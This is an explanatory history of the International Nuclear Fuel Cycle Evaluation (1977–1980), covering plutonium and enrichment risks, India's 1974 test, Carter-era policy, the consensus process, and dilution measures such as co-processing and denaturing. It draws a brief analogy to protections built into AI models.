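# The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–1980): its verdict on technical fixes for proliferation, and what that implies for AI misuse

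## How civilian nuclear fuel can lead to weapons, and why the evaluation was called

The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) was a study of civilian nuclear power that ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Experts from 66 countries and five international organisations examined whether governments could change how the industry makes, uses and disposes of its fuel so that it still produced electricity but no longer helped anyone acquire nuclear weapons. The participants concluded that new technical processes could make only a limited contribution to preventing proliferation. The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980), a summary by one of the participating organisations, puts institutional arrangements and better inspection ahead of new technical processes.

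Two kinds of adversary might misuse a civilian nuclear plant. The government that controls it might take its own material for bombs, which specialists call diversion. A thief, or more plausibly an armed group, would have to seize the material from somebody else. A measure that stops the thief may barely slow the government. Developers of AI models now face the related question of whether protections built into a model can stop misuse by someone who has their own copy of it.

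### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in weight. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily in an ordinary reactor and releases energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not split readily there. The most common power reactor, the light-water reactor, needs a higher share of uranium-235, so after miners extract the ore and mills refine it, an enrichment plant raises that share to roughly 3 to 5 percent. A factory makes the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies, and the operator replaces a quarter to a third of those in the reactor every year. The fuel cycle is the whole chain from the mine to final waste disposal.

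Material that someone could use in a weapon can appear at two points in this chain: enrichment and reprocessing.

Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as low-enriched, and nobody can make a weapon from it without enriching it further. At 20 percent or more, it counts as highly enriched and may be usable in a weapon. Reactor fuel is far below 20 percent, so the worry is the enrichment plant, because a country that can enrich uranium for reactors has most of what it needs to enrich it further. Few countries could do this at the time. Centrifuges were the newer and more compact enrichment technology, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) lists the Netherlands as the only state without nuclear weapons that had a civilian centrifuge plant. West Germany and Japan planned to follow in the 1980s. The report came from a parallel American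 study, the Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program (NASAP).

This scarcity made enrichment look like a problem for later. In *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an MIT working paper written weeks before the evaluation opened, Moniz and Neff (1977) thought centrifuges were unlikely to pose a serious challenge for at least a decade. That was too optimistic, because by April 1979 the *Washington Post* was reporting that Pakistan was trying to build a secret enrichment plant.

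Plutonium was the more immediate concern. It barely exists in nature, but every uranium-fuelled power reactor makes it, because some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A light-water reactor running for a year at one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, discharges about 30 tonnes of spent fuel containing about 250 kilograms of plutonium. The Canadian type, which uses natural uranium and heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen), produces about 500 kilograms for the same output. Moniz and Neff put the amount needed for an explosive at several kilograms, so a year's spent fuel from either reactor contains enough plutonium for many explosives.

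The fuel around this plutonium protects it. Plutonium makes up less than 1 percent of the spent fuel, and the fragments of split atoms mixed in with it are so radioactive that people can work on the fuel only by remote handling. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and leftover uranium from spent fuel, removes that protection. This separation is also easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements that chemistry can separate, whereas two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically. By 1980, more than ten states without nuclear weapons had run some kind of reprocessing facility, if only in a laboratory.

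### Why anyone wanted to separate plutonium

In a once-through cycle, the operator stores or buries the spent fuel and nobody separates the plutonium. Most power reactors worked this way in the late 1970s, and the U.S. Department of Energy used the light-water reactor on a once-through cycle as its benchmark for judging the alternatives. No stage of that cycle contains material that can be used directly in a weapon, though the department added that the benchmark's risk might still be too high.

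In a closed cycle, a reprocessing plant recovers the plutonium and a factory makes it into new fuel. For ordinary reactors, this is mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium oxide with about 5 percent plutonium oxide. Recycling saves a modest amount of uranium. Moniz and Neff estimated that it would cut the uranium needs of a growing American reactor fleet by 20 to 25 percent.

The breeder reactor offered a larger benefit, because it turns uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it consumes plutonium. Breeders could stretch the world's uranium about fiftyfold, but only with an industry that ran on plutonium. By NASAP's figures, operators of a one-gigawatt breeder would load about 2,000 kilograms of plutonium every year and take out about 10 percent more. At any time, at least another 2,500 kilograms per reactor, and probably several times that, would be in processing, in storage or in transit.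 Comparing these amounts with the 250 kilograms from a light-water reactor understates the change, because those 250 kilograms stay inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, whereas much of the breeder's plutonium would be in fresh fuel or in bulk, without that protection.

Governments had reasons to accept this. Western Europe and Japan depended on imported energy, had little uranium of their own, and had just lived through the oil shock of 1973. Nuclear waste was another reason. At least six countries, including Sweden, Japan and West Germany, had laws that held up new reactors until there was progress on waste disposal, and in several places that had come to mean reprocessing.

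Moniz and Neff doubted the need to hurry into recycling. They estimated that it would raise or lower the cost of nuclear electricity by a few percent at most, and that the United States had enough uranium to put off the decision for perhaps two decades. They also thought reprocessing had a weak technical case as a way of managing waste. But they conceded that a country without uranium might value even a small gain in independence. The American argument was least likely to persuade such countries, because it depended on American uranium supplies.

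### The government and the thief

Someone stealing plutonium has to get past guards, carry the material off and then process it without the help of a national laboratory. Making the material heavier, more radioactive or harder to process gives people more time to recover it. Moniz and Neff thought physical security and technical measures together could plausibly meet this threat, if countries could agree on an acceptable level of risk.

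Unlike a thief, a government already controls the material, employs the chemists, and can rebuild the plant, so the evaluation judged the protections against theft largely ineffective against governments. The prospect that others will find out and respond before it has a weapon is what restrains a government. That requires a real chance of detection, some international means of responding, and enough time for the response to matter.

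International safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks each country's own accounts of its nuclear material through reports, inspections, independent measurements and surveillance equipment. By the end of the 1970s, more than 100 states without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire them and accepting these checks on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Inspectors can report a suspected diversion, but they have no power to withhold the plutonium.

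Stocks of separated plutonium weaken this arrangement by shortening the time between a country breaking its agreements and having a weapon. Moniz and Neff feared that this could take only days if the country had made its other preparations in advance. A government could also drift towards a weapons capability without having decided to build a weapon, by adopting reprocessing for ordinary commercial reasons. They called this latent proliferation.

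A serious objection to all this was that a government that wants a bomb can build small facilities for the purpose, leave its power industry alone, and may well get better material that way. The U.S. Department of Energy accepted that every weapons programme up to then had used materials and facilities outside international safeguards. It replied that the existence of other routes does not show that nobody would take the civilian one, and cited a press report that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the former leader of Pakistan, had counted on a safeguarded reprocessing plant to give him a weapons capability. Moniz and Neff added that a secret dedicated programme forces a government to make a risky decision and stick to it for years, while a civilian plutonium programme lets it postpone that decision.

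These are good reasons to care about the fuel cycle, but they do not answer the objection. NASAP did not assess the dedicated routes or the motives of particular states, so its comparison of fuel cycles could show which civilian systems were easier to abuse, but not whether a safer fuel cycle would leave fewer countries with bombs.

### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. According to the Nuclear Museum, most of the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1955, and it started up in 1960. The United States provided its heavy water.

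India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana), and had made the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. There was little to enforce either promise. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that IAEA safeguards did not yet exist when Canada and India made their deal, and that the agreement's own controls were minimal.

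The governments also disagreed about what the promise meant. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), an American embassy cable sent on the day of the test, notes that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it would not regard any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, as a peaceful use of plutonium from CIRUS. India had never accepted that reading. It held that a peaceful purpose could include an explosion, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Abraham and Ramana point out that there is no inherent technical difference between setting off a "peaceful" device and setting off any other. Schneider reviewed India's public statements about its nuclear policy and found no deception in them.

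Twelve years after India's 1974 test, *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) still described India as the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. The test showed that a government could turn foreign civilian help into an explosive while maintaining that it had kept its word. Nothing was stolen, so better physical security would not have prevented it. The test did not show that a commercial power industry leads to weapons, because CIRUS was a research reactor and generated no electricity.

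### Carter's proposal

After the test, the main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London to agree rules for their sales, and American policy turned against plutonium. In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976), President Gerald Ford pointed out that nuclear fuel produces plutonium while generating power, and that a chemical process can separate the plutonium. In a passage that Moniz and Neff reproduce, he concluded that reprocessing should not go ahead without sound reason to think the world could overcome the risks.

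Jimmy Carter, who defeated Ford the following month, went further. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977), issued on 7 April, he said that the spread of technologies giving direct access to plutonium or highly enriched uranium would vastly increase the danger, and asked how to prevent it "without forgoing the tangible benefits of nuclear power". He indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, delayed the breeder reactor, and kept the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. He also moved research money into fuel cycles that would avoid direct access to weapons-usable material. The history *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* treats Carter's programme as a marked change in American policy, although Ford had already gone part of the way.

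The evaluation came almost as an afterthought, in the last of Carter's seven points. He said that the United States would explore setting up an international programme to develop alternative fuel cycles, along with measures to assure other countries of fuel supplies and storage for their spent fuel. The idea was that engineers might find a way to run reactors, and perhaps even recycle their fuel, without putting weapons-usable material within easy reach. Countries could then have nuclear power without moving closer to a bomb, and nobody would need to judge their intentions. The assurances were included because a country that trusted its suppliers would have less reason to want its own plutonium.

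Leaders of the main Western economies, meeting in London on 7 and 8 May 1977, accepted the proposal "in principle". Forty countries attended the organising conference in Washington on 19–21 October. Its communiqué committed the participants to reducing the danger of proliferation without jeopardising energy supplies or the development of nuclear power, according to the summary in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation INFCE* by Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions.

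That wording suited governments that wanted opposite things. Carter wanted alternatives to plutonium, while France, West Germany and Japan wanted to make it safe enough to use. Moniz and Neff, writing three weeks earlier, described a belief, particularly strong in those three countries, that the move to plutonium had too much momentum to stop and that the sensible course was to design technical and political fixes for it.

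## How the evaluation worked and what its consensus meant

The Washington conference divided the work among eight groups and let countries volunteer to chair them.

| Working group | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| 1. Fuel and heavy water availability | Canada, Egypt, India |
| 2. Enrichment availability | France, West Germany, Iran |
| 3. Assurances of long-term supply | Australia, Philippines, Switzerland |
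| 4. Reprocessing, plutonium handling, recycle | Japan, United Kingdom |
| 5. Fast breeders | Belgium, Italy, Soviet Union |
| 6. Spent fuel management | Argentina, Spain |
| 7. Waste management and disposal | Finland, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 8. Advanced fuel cycle and reactor concepts | South Korea, Romania, United States |

Several of the volunteers had a stake in their subject. Japan and Britain, which both wanted to reprocess spent fuel, led the group on reprocessing. The Soviet Union co-chaired the group on breeders, and Cook's *How Carter's nuclear policy backfired abroad* counted it among the countries that had overtaken the United States in that technology. The United States wanted alternatives to plutonium and helped lead the group that would have had to find them.

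The groups' 22 co-chairs also formed a Technical Co-ordinating Committee, which wrote the overall summary. They elected Professor Abram Chayes of the American delegation as its temporary chairman and reconfirmed him from meeting to meeting. Chayes had already presided over the Washington conference, so an American held the most prominent post throughout, but he needed the co-chairs' agreement.

Membership grew from 40 countries to 66 by the end. The list in the Commission of the European Communities' report includes India, Pakistan and South Africa, the three countries whose nuclear programmes most worried Washington in 1980. Any conclusion about the dangers of the fuel cycle therefore had to be acceptable to these governments too.

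The evaluation was very large, though the sources disagree about how large. Skjoldebrand counted 134 working-group meetings, about 25,000 pages of reproduced reports and a mailing list of 700 names. The abstract of *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), an article in *Energy Policy*, gives 61 meetings and 519 experts from 46 countries. The larger meeting count may include subgroup meetings that the smaller one leaves out, but that is a guess.

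### The rules

The governments agreed in Washington that the evaluation would be a technical and analytical study, not a negotiation, and that its results would not bind them. They also agreed to work "with mutual respect for each country's choices and decisions in this field", and not to jeopardise any country's existing fuel cycle policies or contracts, provided that the agreed safeguards applied.

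Under these rules, a government planning a reprocessing plant could send its engineers without putting the plant at risk, which is probably why so many governments joined. But the rules also made it hard for the participants to conclude that anyone's plans were a mistake.

The groups wrote by consensus, and none of their reports carried a dissenting view. The final conference, held in Vienna on 25–27 February 1980, welcomed this but added that not every member agreed with every word. It released the eight reports and the committee's Summary and Overview, which the IAEA printed as the *INFCE summary volume* (1980). The evaluation made no policy recommendations because the participants had never meant to negotiate any.

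The closing communiqué ended by repeating, in nearly the same words, the participants' October 1977 statement that countries could reduce the danger of proliferation without holding back nuclear power. It presented the intervening work as having strengthened this view.

### How the rules shaped the findings

Carter had wanted an evaluation with a more specific aim. His original directive, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), called for one concerned with developing and promoting "alternative, non-sensitive, nuclear fuel cycles". An obvious way to do this would have been to rank the existing cycles by how easily a government could misuse them, and then look for better ones.

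The evaluation produced no ranking of the fuel cycles. According to the Commission of the European Communities, the stated reason was that the cycles were at different stages of development, countries had different parts of them, and safeguards and institutions would keep changing, so no single judgement could be valid both then and in the future. This reasoning has some merit, since a breeder programme in a country with nuclear weapons does not pose the same risk as one in a country that wants them. But a ranking would also have put some participants' national programmes at the bottom, which would have been very awkward under the rule about respecting each country's choices. The National Security Archive attributes the missing ranking to divisions among the participants.

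The breeder group went further than declining to rank the fuel cycles. According to Hanrahan (1980), in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, a staff paper for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the group estimated that diversion risks from the breeder cycle presented no greater difficulties than those from light-water reactors with plutonium recycling. It thought that in the long term they were no greater than even those from the once-through cycle. The last comparison is surprising, given how much separated plutonium a breeder industry would handle every year. It depends largely on the words "in the long term", because spent fuel loses its protective radioactivity over many decades. A group led by countries without breeder programmes seems very unlikely to have chosen that emphasis, although nothing in the record shows that the chairs imposed it.

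Sometimes the participants handled a disagreement by printing both positions, as they did on whether plutonium from commercial power reactors could be used in weapons. The overview described this plutonium as an unattractive route to weapons compared with plutonium from a dedicated military programme. It then noted that the U.S. government had declared it usable in weapons, and that no other nuclear-weapon state had challenged this. Readers who wanted to continue with plutonium and readers who wanted to stop could therefore both quote the overview in support.

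National interests could also shape the drafting directly. Many American supply contracts gave Washington a right of prior consent, so the customer needed American permission before reprocessing the fuel. One of the evaluation's conclusions was that, if circumstances had not changed, suppliers should use such rights predictably and in line with what both sides had understood when they agreed to them. *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond*, a secret memorandum to Carter (Vance and Smith, 1980), noted that the Japanese had formulated this conclusion. Japan particularly resented having to ask Washington for permission case by case.

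### NASAP, the American parallel study

NASAP, the parallel American study, examined many of the same questions as the international one but did not need 66 governments to agree. A division of the U.S. Department of Energy's nuclear reactor office ran it. Seven national laboratories, 13 research organisations, 10 nuclear companies and 5 universities prepared more than 50 studies. The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped shape the analysis and review the results.

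Henry Rowen of Stanford University convened an outside panel to review the work periodically. Its members included Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group; Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago; and people from the engineering firm Bechtel and the electricity company Commonwealth Edison. The department took public comments on a draft and published the nine-volume report in June 1980, four months after the Vienna conference. It accepted sole responsibility for the content and warned readers not to treat the report as a consensus of its contributors.

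NASAP used that freedom to compare fuel cycles, and judged the light-water reactor with stored spent fuel more resistant to proliferation than any cycle involving highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. In a passage that Hanrahan quotes, it described recycling systems as vulnerable to a wide range of threats, and current once-through cycles as vulnerable to only the most sophisticated ones. So a technical comparison was possible, at least for systems as they stood. But NASAP was hardly neutral either. It was the work of a government that had already deferred reprocessing, and its ranking matched that policy.

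### The forecast for 2000

The world's need for uranium, enrichment and reprocessing depended on how many reactors it would build, so the participants needed a forecast. They based it on governments' national estimates and studies by two international energy agencies. Hanrahan compared the participants' figures with July 1979 projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. All the figures are in gigawatts and exclude the communist countries.

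| Year | INFCE | EIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 245–274 | 216–247 |
| 1990 | 373–462 | 305–376 |
| 1995 | 550–770 | 418–552 |
| 2000 | 850–1,200 | 550–750 |

Through 1995, the evaluation's low estimate was about the same as the EIA's high one, and for 2000 it was 100 gigawatts higher. Actual capacity in 2000 was roughly 350 gigawatts worldwide, even counting the countries the forecasts left out. The evaluation's low estimate for that year was more than twice the actual figure, and the EIA's low estimate was more than 50 percent too high.

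The size of the error mattered because it affected the case for breeders. Breeders save uranium but cost more to build than ordinary reactors. The saving justifies the extra cost only if uranium becomes scarce and expensive enough, which depends on how many ordinary reactors use it.

The evaluation put uranium demand in 2000 at about 117,000 to 208,000 short tons of uranium oxide a year. Mines could produce about 51,000 tons in 1978. The participants thought production could peak at 143,000 to 156,000 tons in the 1990s under the best conditions, then fall to 26,000 tons by 2025 as the known deposits ran out. At the top of the range, demand in 2000 would exceed the best possible production by at least a third. Simply scaling demand down in proportion to the EIA's forecast gives roughly 76,000 to 130,000 tons, which the mines could have supplied at their peak.

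The participants thought that the industry could meet demand until 2000 if it explored and invested enough, and that much of the new supply would have to come from undiscovered deposits. They worried about supply after that, because a reactor that started up in 2000 would need fuel for decades, just as production from known deposits was falling. Breeders would also take a long time to develop, so a government that believed the high forecast had reason to start early. It would have to accept what the Commission of the European Communities called a substantial economic penalty in the first stages, in return for security later.

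One likely reason the estimates were so high is that governments supplied many of them. A nuclear ministry's estimate of its own future programme partly reflects its ambitions, and participants who had promised to respect each other's choices could not easily object that the reactors would never be built. The U.S. Department of Energy also noted that every forecast of nuclear energy had been falling for several years, so numbers collected early in the two-year study were likely to be too high by the end.

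Before the Vienna conference, Vance and Smith told Carter that the growth projections were outdated and "much too high", and that there was far less need for early commercial breeders than parts of the report suggested. They planned to say so at the conference. By May 1980, *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions*, a decision paper for the Policy Review Committee of Carter's National Security Council, listed slipping demand, growing uranium supplies and rising breeder costs as reasons to hold off on plutonium.

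Better forecasts would have weakened the case for breeders without ending it, because a country that imports all its uranium can worry about an embargo even when uranium is cheap.

### What the Americans thought they had won and lost

American expectations had fallen well before the evaluation finished. Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative for non-proliferation, wrote to the president in July 1979 that the evaluation would come up with no "fixes", in the fuel cycle or in hardware, that would significantly reduce the potential for diversion (*Memorandum From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith*). In the same memorandum, he passed on the State Department's prediction of "only modest results".

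An internal American assessment, *INFCE Status Report*, looked ahead to the outcome and set out what it called the conventional view among the U.S. officials working on the evaluation. They expected some gains:

- The participants would accept that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic advantages.
- They would play down developing countries' need for reprocessing and breeders.
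- They would accept that disposing of spent fuel was technically feasible and that reprocessing had no advantage for waste disposal.
- They would agree to lower the enrichment of fuel for research reactors.

The officials expected to lose several arguments. They thought the evaluation would accept "grossly exaggerated" growth forecasts, seriously underestimate future uranium supplies, and present a strong economic case for the breeder. They also expected it to minimise the proliferation risks of plutonium, coming close to saying that all fuel cycles were equal, and to treat safeguards and vague institutional measures as an adequate answer.

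The first three losses amount to one. The high growth forecast raised the expected demand for uranium, pessimism about supply made that demand look impossible to meet, and together they made the breeder look necessary. If the Americans had won the argument about growth, they would have been much closer to winning the other two.

The gains on cost and waste were valuable because they undercut two common reasons for separating plutonium soon. Smith had found fairly wide acceptance of both points by July 1979, but states that accepted them did not have to change their plans. Vance and Smith reported that some states still wanted to recycle plutonium in ordinary reactors because they were unsure of their access to uranium, or because they thought reprocessing before waste disposal was politically useful even if technically unnecessary. Britain and France also had a commercial interest because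 they sold reprocessing to other countries. Vance and Smith conceded that where national views differed, usually only a small minority shared the American one.

### What the consensus was worth

Governments on all sides could find support in the reports for what they already wanted to do. The Commission of the European Communities concluded that the results had largely confirmed its policy of keeping plutonium recycling open. When an MP asked in the British Parliament whether the evaluation had vindicated Britain's stand on reprocessing, Norman Lamont answered for the government that the 60 or so participating governments had "adopted" the reports (Hansard, 1980). But the Vienna conference had only "received" the reports, passed them to governments for consideration and repeated that nobody was committed to the results.

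The IAEA also overstated the outcome. Its report on 1980 said the evaluation had concluded that the world's future prosperity required nuclear power to keep growing on a large scale. The communiqué had said only that nuclear energy was expected to play a larger role and should be widely available.

Washington, by contrast, had to distance itself from the evaluation's text. Hanrahan warned the nuclear regulators that people were citing passages favourable to reprocessing as if the United States agreed with them. His office drafted a reply that drew on Smith's statement in Vienna that no nation necessarily endorsed every sentence. Yet *Carter. NLC-7-31-7-19-3* (2021), an archive's summary of a memorandum on the press reaction, records a complaint that Smith's own speech departed from the approved text by accepting the evaluation's judgement against generalising about the relative risks of fuel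 cycles.

The participants also disagreed about what the consensus was. According to a State Department telegram, a Japanese delegation objected that an American paper on the next steps did not match Japan's view of the "INFCE consensus". Japan's main complaint was that the United States wanted universal economic criteria for deciding when a country's fuel cycle activities were justified. The evaluation had avoided that kind of judgement, and Japan did not want it reintroduced.

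The results were not binding, but they helped to shift American policy. In February 1980, Vance and Smith asked Carter to let the advanced European countries and Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel for several years at a time, and use the plutonium in breeder and advanced reactor research. Their main argument was that these programmes would continue whatever Washington did. They added that the change would be consistent with the evaluation's findings, which had affirmed the programmes' importance. Carter approved talks on these lines in the summer of 1980, but he lost the November election before they produced an agreement.

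## Diluting or mixing the dangerous material

Hanrahan lists ten technical measures that the evaluation considered, and calls them familiar. Four work by dilution: co-processing, co-conversion, denaturing, and lower enrichment for research reactor fuel. Each mixes weapons-usable material with material that can't be used in a weapon, so that nobody can simply take the dangerous part.

How hard a mixture is to separate depends on what is in it. Co-processing and co-conversion mix plutonium with uranium, and the two can be separated chemically. Separating the uranium isotopes mixed in denaturing and research reactor conversion requires an enrichment plant.

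### Keeping uranium with the plutonium

In ordinary reprocessing, separated plutonium usually leaves the plant as an oxide powder. A second plant, which may be far away, blends it into mixed-oxide fuel. In between, the undiluted plutonium sits in storage and travels by road, where a thief has the best chance of taking it.

In co-conversion, the plant still separates the plutonium from the uranium, but the operator blends the two solutions before turning them into powder. This produces a mixed oxide instead of pure plutonium oxide, although pure plutonium still exists in solution inside the plant for a while. An operator who wants pure plutonium can skip the blending.

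Co-processing changes an earlier step by keeping some of the uranium with the plutonium all the way through, so plutonium is never alone at any stage in the plant. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the mixture would never contain more than 20 to 25 percent plutonium by weight. The operator would have to change how the plant runs to get pure plutonium.

Either measure protects against theft partly by making the material bulkier. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Plutonium oxide is about 88 percent plutonium, so about 9 kilograms of the pure oxide contains that much. If plutonium oxide makes up only 5 percent of a mixed oxide, the same plutonium is spread through 9.1 ÷ 0.05, or about 180 kilograms. A thief would have to carry off twenty times the weight and then still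 do some chemistry to separate the plutonium. In spent fuel from a light-water reactor, 8 kilograms of plutonium is spread through roughly a tonne of material, which is also dangerously radioactive.

The 5 percent figure overstates the protection these measures offer, however, because it describes finished fuel for ordinary reactors. The U.S. Department of Energy expected that a reprocessing plant doing its own mixing might ship powder with 10 or 15 percent plutonium oxide and leave the fuel factory to add the rest of the uranium. Powder containing a significant quantity of plutonium would then weigh 60 to 90 kilograms, or about 40 kilograms at the 20 to 25 percent that co-processing allowed. After negotiations with the Carter administration, Japan later adopted a form of co-conversion at its Tokai plant and chose a mixture of half uranium and half plutonium, in which a significant quantity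 takes only about 18 kilograms of powder.

Breeder fuel needs 15 to 25 percent plutonium to work, and the department considered material in that range usable in a weapon, at least in theory, without any separation. Dilution therefore helped most with recycling in ordinary reactors, but Hanrahan reported that most countries that planned to use plutonium mainly wanted it for breeders.

Cost was not a major obstacle to co-processing, which was the cheapest and least disruptive of the modifications that the U.S. Department of Energy assessed. The department estimated that it would add less than 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour, when nuclear electricity cost about 1.5 cents. That is at most 1 percent, or around $900,000 a year for a large reactor.

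For that price, the department thought co-processing would significantly reduce vulnerability to theft. Making thieves carry more weight and do more chemistry was worthwhile because the guards were not always much of an obstacle. *A Review of the Nuclear Safeguards Problem* (Argonne National Laboratory, 1979) described the guards at American nuclear sites as mostly watchmen, powerless against a well-prepared paramilitary group.

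The U.S. Department of Energy found that co-processing had much less benefit against the government that owned the plant. The operator could easily modify the plant to produce pure plutonium, or the government could take the mixed powder and separate it elsewhere. The department estimated in one passage that preparing the separate facility could take up to twice as long as for pure plutonium oxide, but in another that it would take only slightly longer. It thought recovering the plutonium could take about a week once the facility was ready. Co-processing would not move a country with reactors but no reprocessing plant any further from a weapon, because its recycled fuel would arrive as a mixture anyway.

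The remaining benefit of co-processing was a better chance of catching a government that cheated. Ordinary reprocessing plants normally produce pure plutonium, so finding it there proves nothing. If a government had agreed to run only co-processing plants, inspectors who found pure plutonium anywhere would have evidence of a violation. This would help against a government trying to hide what it was doing, but not against one that openly took over its plant. It would also require inspectors to be there to find the plutonium, and Argonne National Laboratory counted 72 full-time IAEA inspectors in 1979 for hundreds of facilities.

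In 1980, the U.S. Department of Energy knew of no demonstrated reprocessing technique that would prevent an operator from separating plutonium, either with the technique as it was or after easy modifications. It still recommended more work on co-processing because the measure was cheap and did some good.

### Denaturing and the thorium cycle

Denaturing nuclear fuel means diluting its uranium-233 or uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 that the mixture cannot be used in a weapon, much as manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable. Ordinary reactor fuel is already denatured, because 95 percent or more of its uranium is uranium-238. The more ambitious idea was to denature fuel made from thorium.

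Thorium, a metal more common than uranium, cannot run a reactor by itself, so the operator first loads it alongside uranium-235 or plutonium. Some of the thorium absorbs neutrons and becomes uranium-233, which splits readily and can fuel the next reactor. A thorium cycle would stretch uranium supplies and seems at first to avoid plutonium.

The U.S. Department of Energy judged uranium-233 to be, in principle, as usable in weapons as uranium-235 or plutonium. Anyone who obtained fresh fuel made only of thorium and uranium-233 could separate the uranium-233 chemically, because thorium and uranium are different elements. Some gas-cooled reactor designs had a similar weakness because they mixed thorium with highly enriched uranium.

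Denaturing deals with this by mixing uranium-238 with the thorium and uranium-233 before the fuel is made, so that a chemist can recover only diluted uranium from it. Undoing the dilution requires an enrichment plant, which is beyond nearly all thieves and was then beyond most governments. The barrier is somewhat lower than with uranium-235, because uranium-233 differs more in weight from uranium-238 and so is easier to separate from it.

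But denatured fuel still produces plutonium, because some of the uranium-238 that protects the fresh fuel turns into plutonium in the reactor. It produces less than ordinary uranium fuel does, because thorium replaces much of the uranium-238. Adding more uranium-238 makes the fresh fuel harder to use in a weapon, but it also increases the amount of plutonium in the spent fuel.

The U.S. Department of Energy concluded that plutonium cannot be made unusable by mixing its isotopes, as uranium-235 can be by adding uranium-238. A thorium cycle needs reprocessing to recover uranium-233, and a plant that can do this also has access to the plutonium in the spent fuel. Supporters of the denatured cycle therefore tended to want reprocessing done in a few guarded centres, with other countries receiving only the denatured fuel, so that much of the protection would come from who owns the plants.

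The thorium cycle was also far from commercial use, which the evaluation judged unlikely before 2000, according to Hanrahan. The U.S. Department of Energy wanted to finish testing a thorium breeder core in a light-water reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, but it saw no significant advantage in proliferation resistance over the plutonium breeder. More than four decades later, thorium power is still experimental.

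### How strong the isotopic barrier was

The department also compared the barriers in light-water reactor fuel. Enriching the fresh fuel requires overcoming an isotopic barrier, while extracting plutonium from the spent fuel requires overcoming a chemical barrier and a great deal of radiation.

The U.S. Department of Energy thought the isotopic barrier was the stronger one. It estimated that competent people with no enrichment experience would need several years and about $100 million to build and test a plant that could supply tens of weapons a year. A reprocessing plant on the same scale would take one or two years and tens of millions of dollars.

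Spent fuel is far more dangerous to handle, but the department based its judgement on how much people knew at the time. Reprocessing methods were widely published and several countries had trained staff, whereas few had experience of enrichment. The department warned that this difference could shrink if enrichment plants became common or the technology became easier. It estimated that a country that already had a centrifuge plant could produce highly enriched uranium within weeks if it used the whole plant for that.

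The warning was justified. Pakistan built its weapons programme around centrifuges, and a network run by one of its scientists, Abdul Qadeer Khan, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Isotopic dilution is still a very good defence against thieves, but it works against governments only to the extent that they are kept from having enrichment plants.

### Converting research reactors

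Research reactors supply neutrons for doing experiments, testing materials and making medical isotopes. Most are much smaller than power reactors, but many were built to run on highly enriched uranium, which fits the most uranium-235 into a compact core. By the late 1970s, they were spread across dozens of countries, often at universities.

According to typical figures from the U.S. Department of Energy, such reactors used 0.6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at one megawatt, 8.4 kilograms at ten megawatts and 121 kilograms at a hundred. The IAEA's significant quantity for this material is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A small university reactor would take decades to use that much, while the largest reactors used several times as much in a year.

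Critical facilities, which are very low-power reactors for testing core designs, were a particular worry. Those used for breeder research held from a few kilograms to a few tonnes of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Their fuel barely becomes radioactive in use, so radiation does not protect it from theft the way it protects spent power-reactor fuel.

Governments could want this material too. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium at its research reactors, which were under IAEA safeguards. The Gulf War stopped the programme. Low-enriched fuel would have been useless for this plan unless Iraq could enrich it further, which it was struggling to do.

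Conversion means keeping the reactor but replacing its fuel with a low-enriched kind. The core still needs about as much uranium-235 as before, or slightly more. Low-enriched fuel also contains perhaps four times as much uranium-238 as uranium-235, and all of it has to fit into the same space. The fuel must therefore contain far more uranium per cubic centimetre, and most of the technical work since 1978 has gone into making fuels that dense. Engineers must also redesign the core to offer the same range of experiments, which Argonne National Laboratory's *m3 program impact story* (2022) compares to making a petrol engine run on diesel.

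The American programme began in 1978, and Argonne did much of the engineering. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in 1980 that existing technology could bring most research reactors down to between 20 and 40 percent enrichment with little loss of performance. The department wanted to demonstrate fuel below 20 percent by 1984. France was developing a fuel enriched to only 7 percent.

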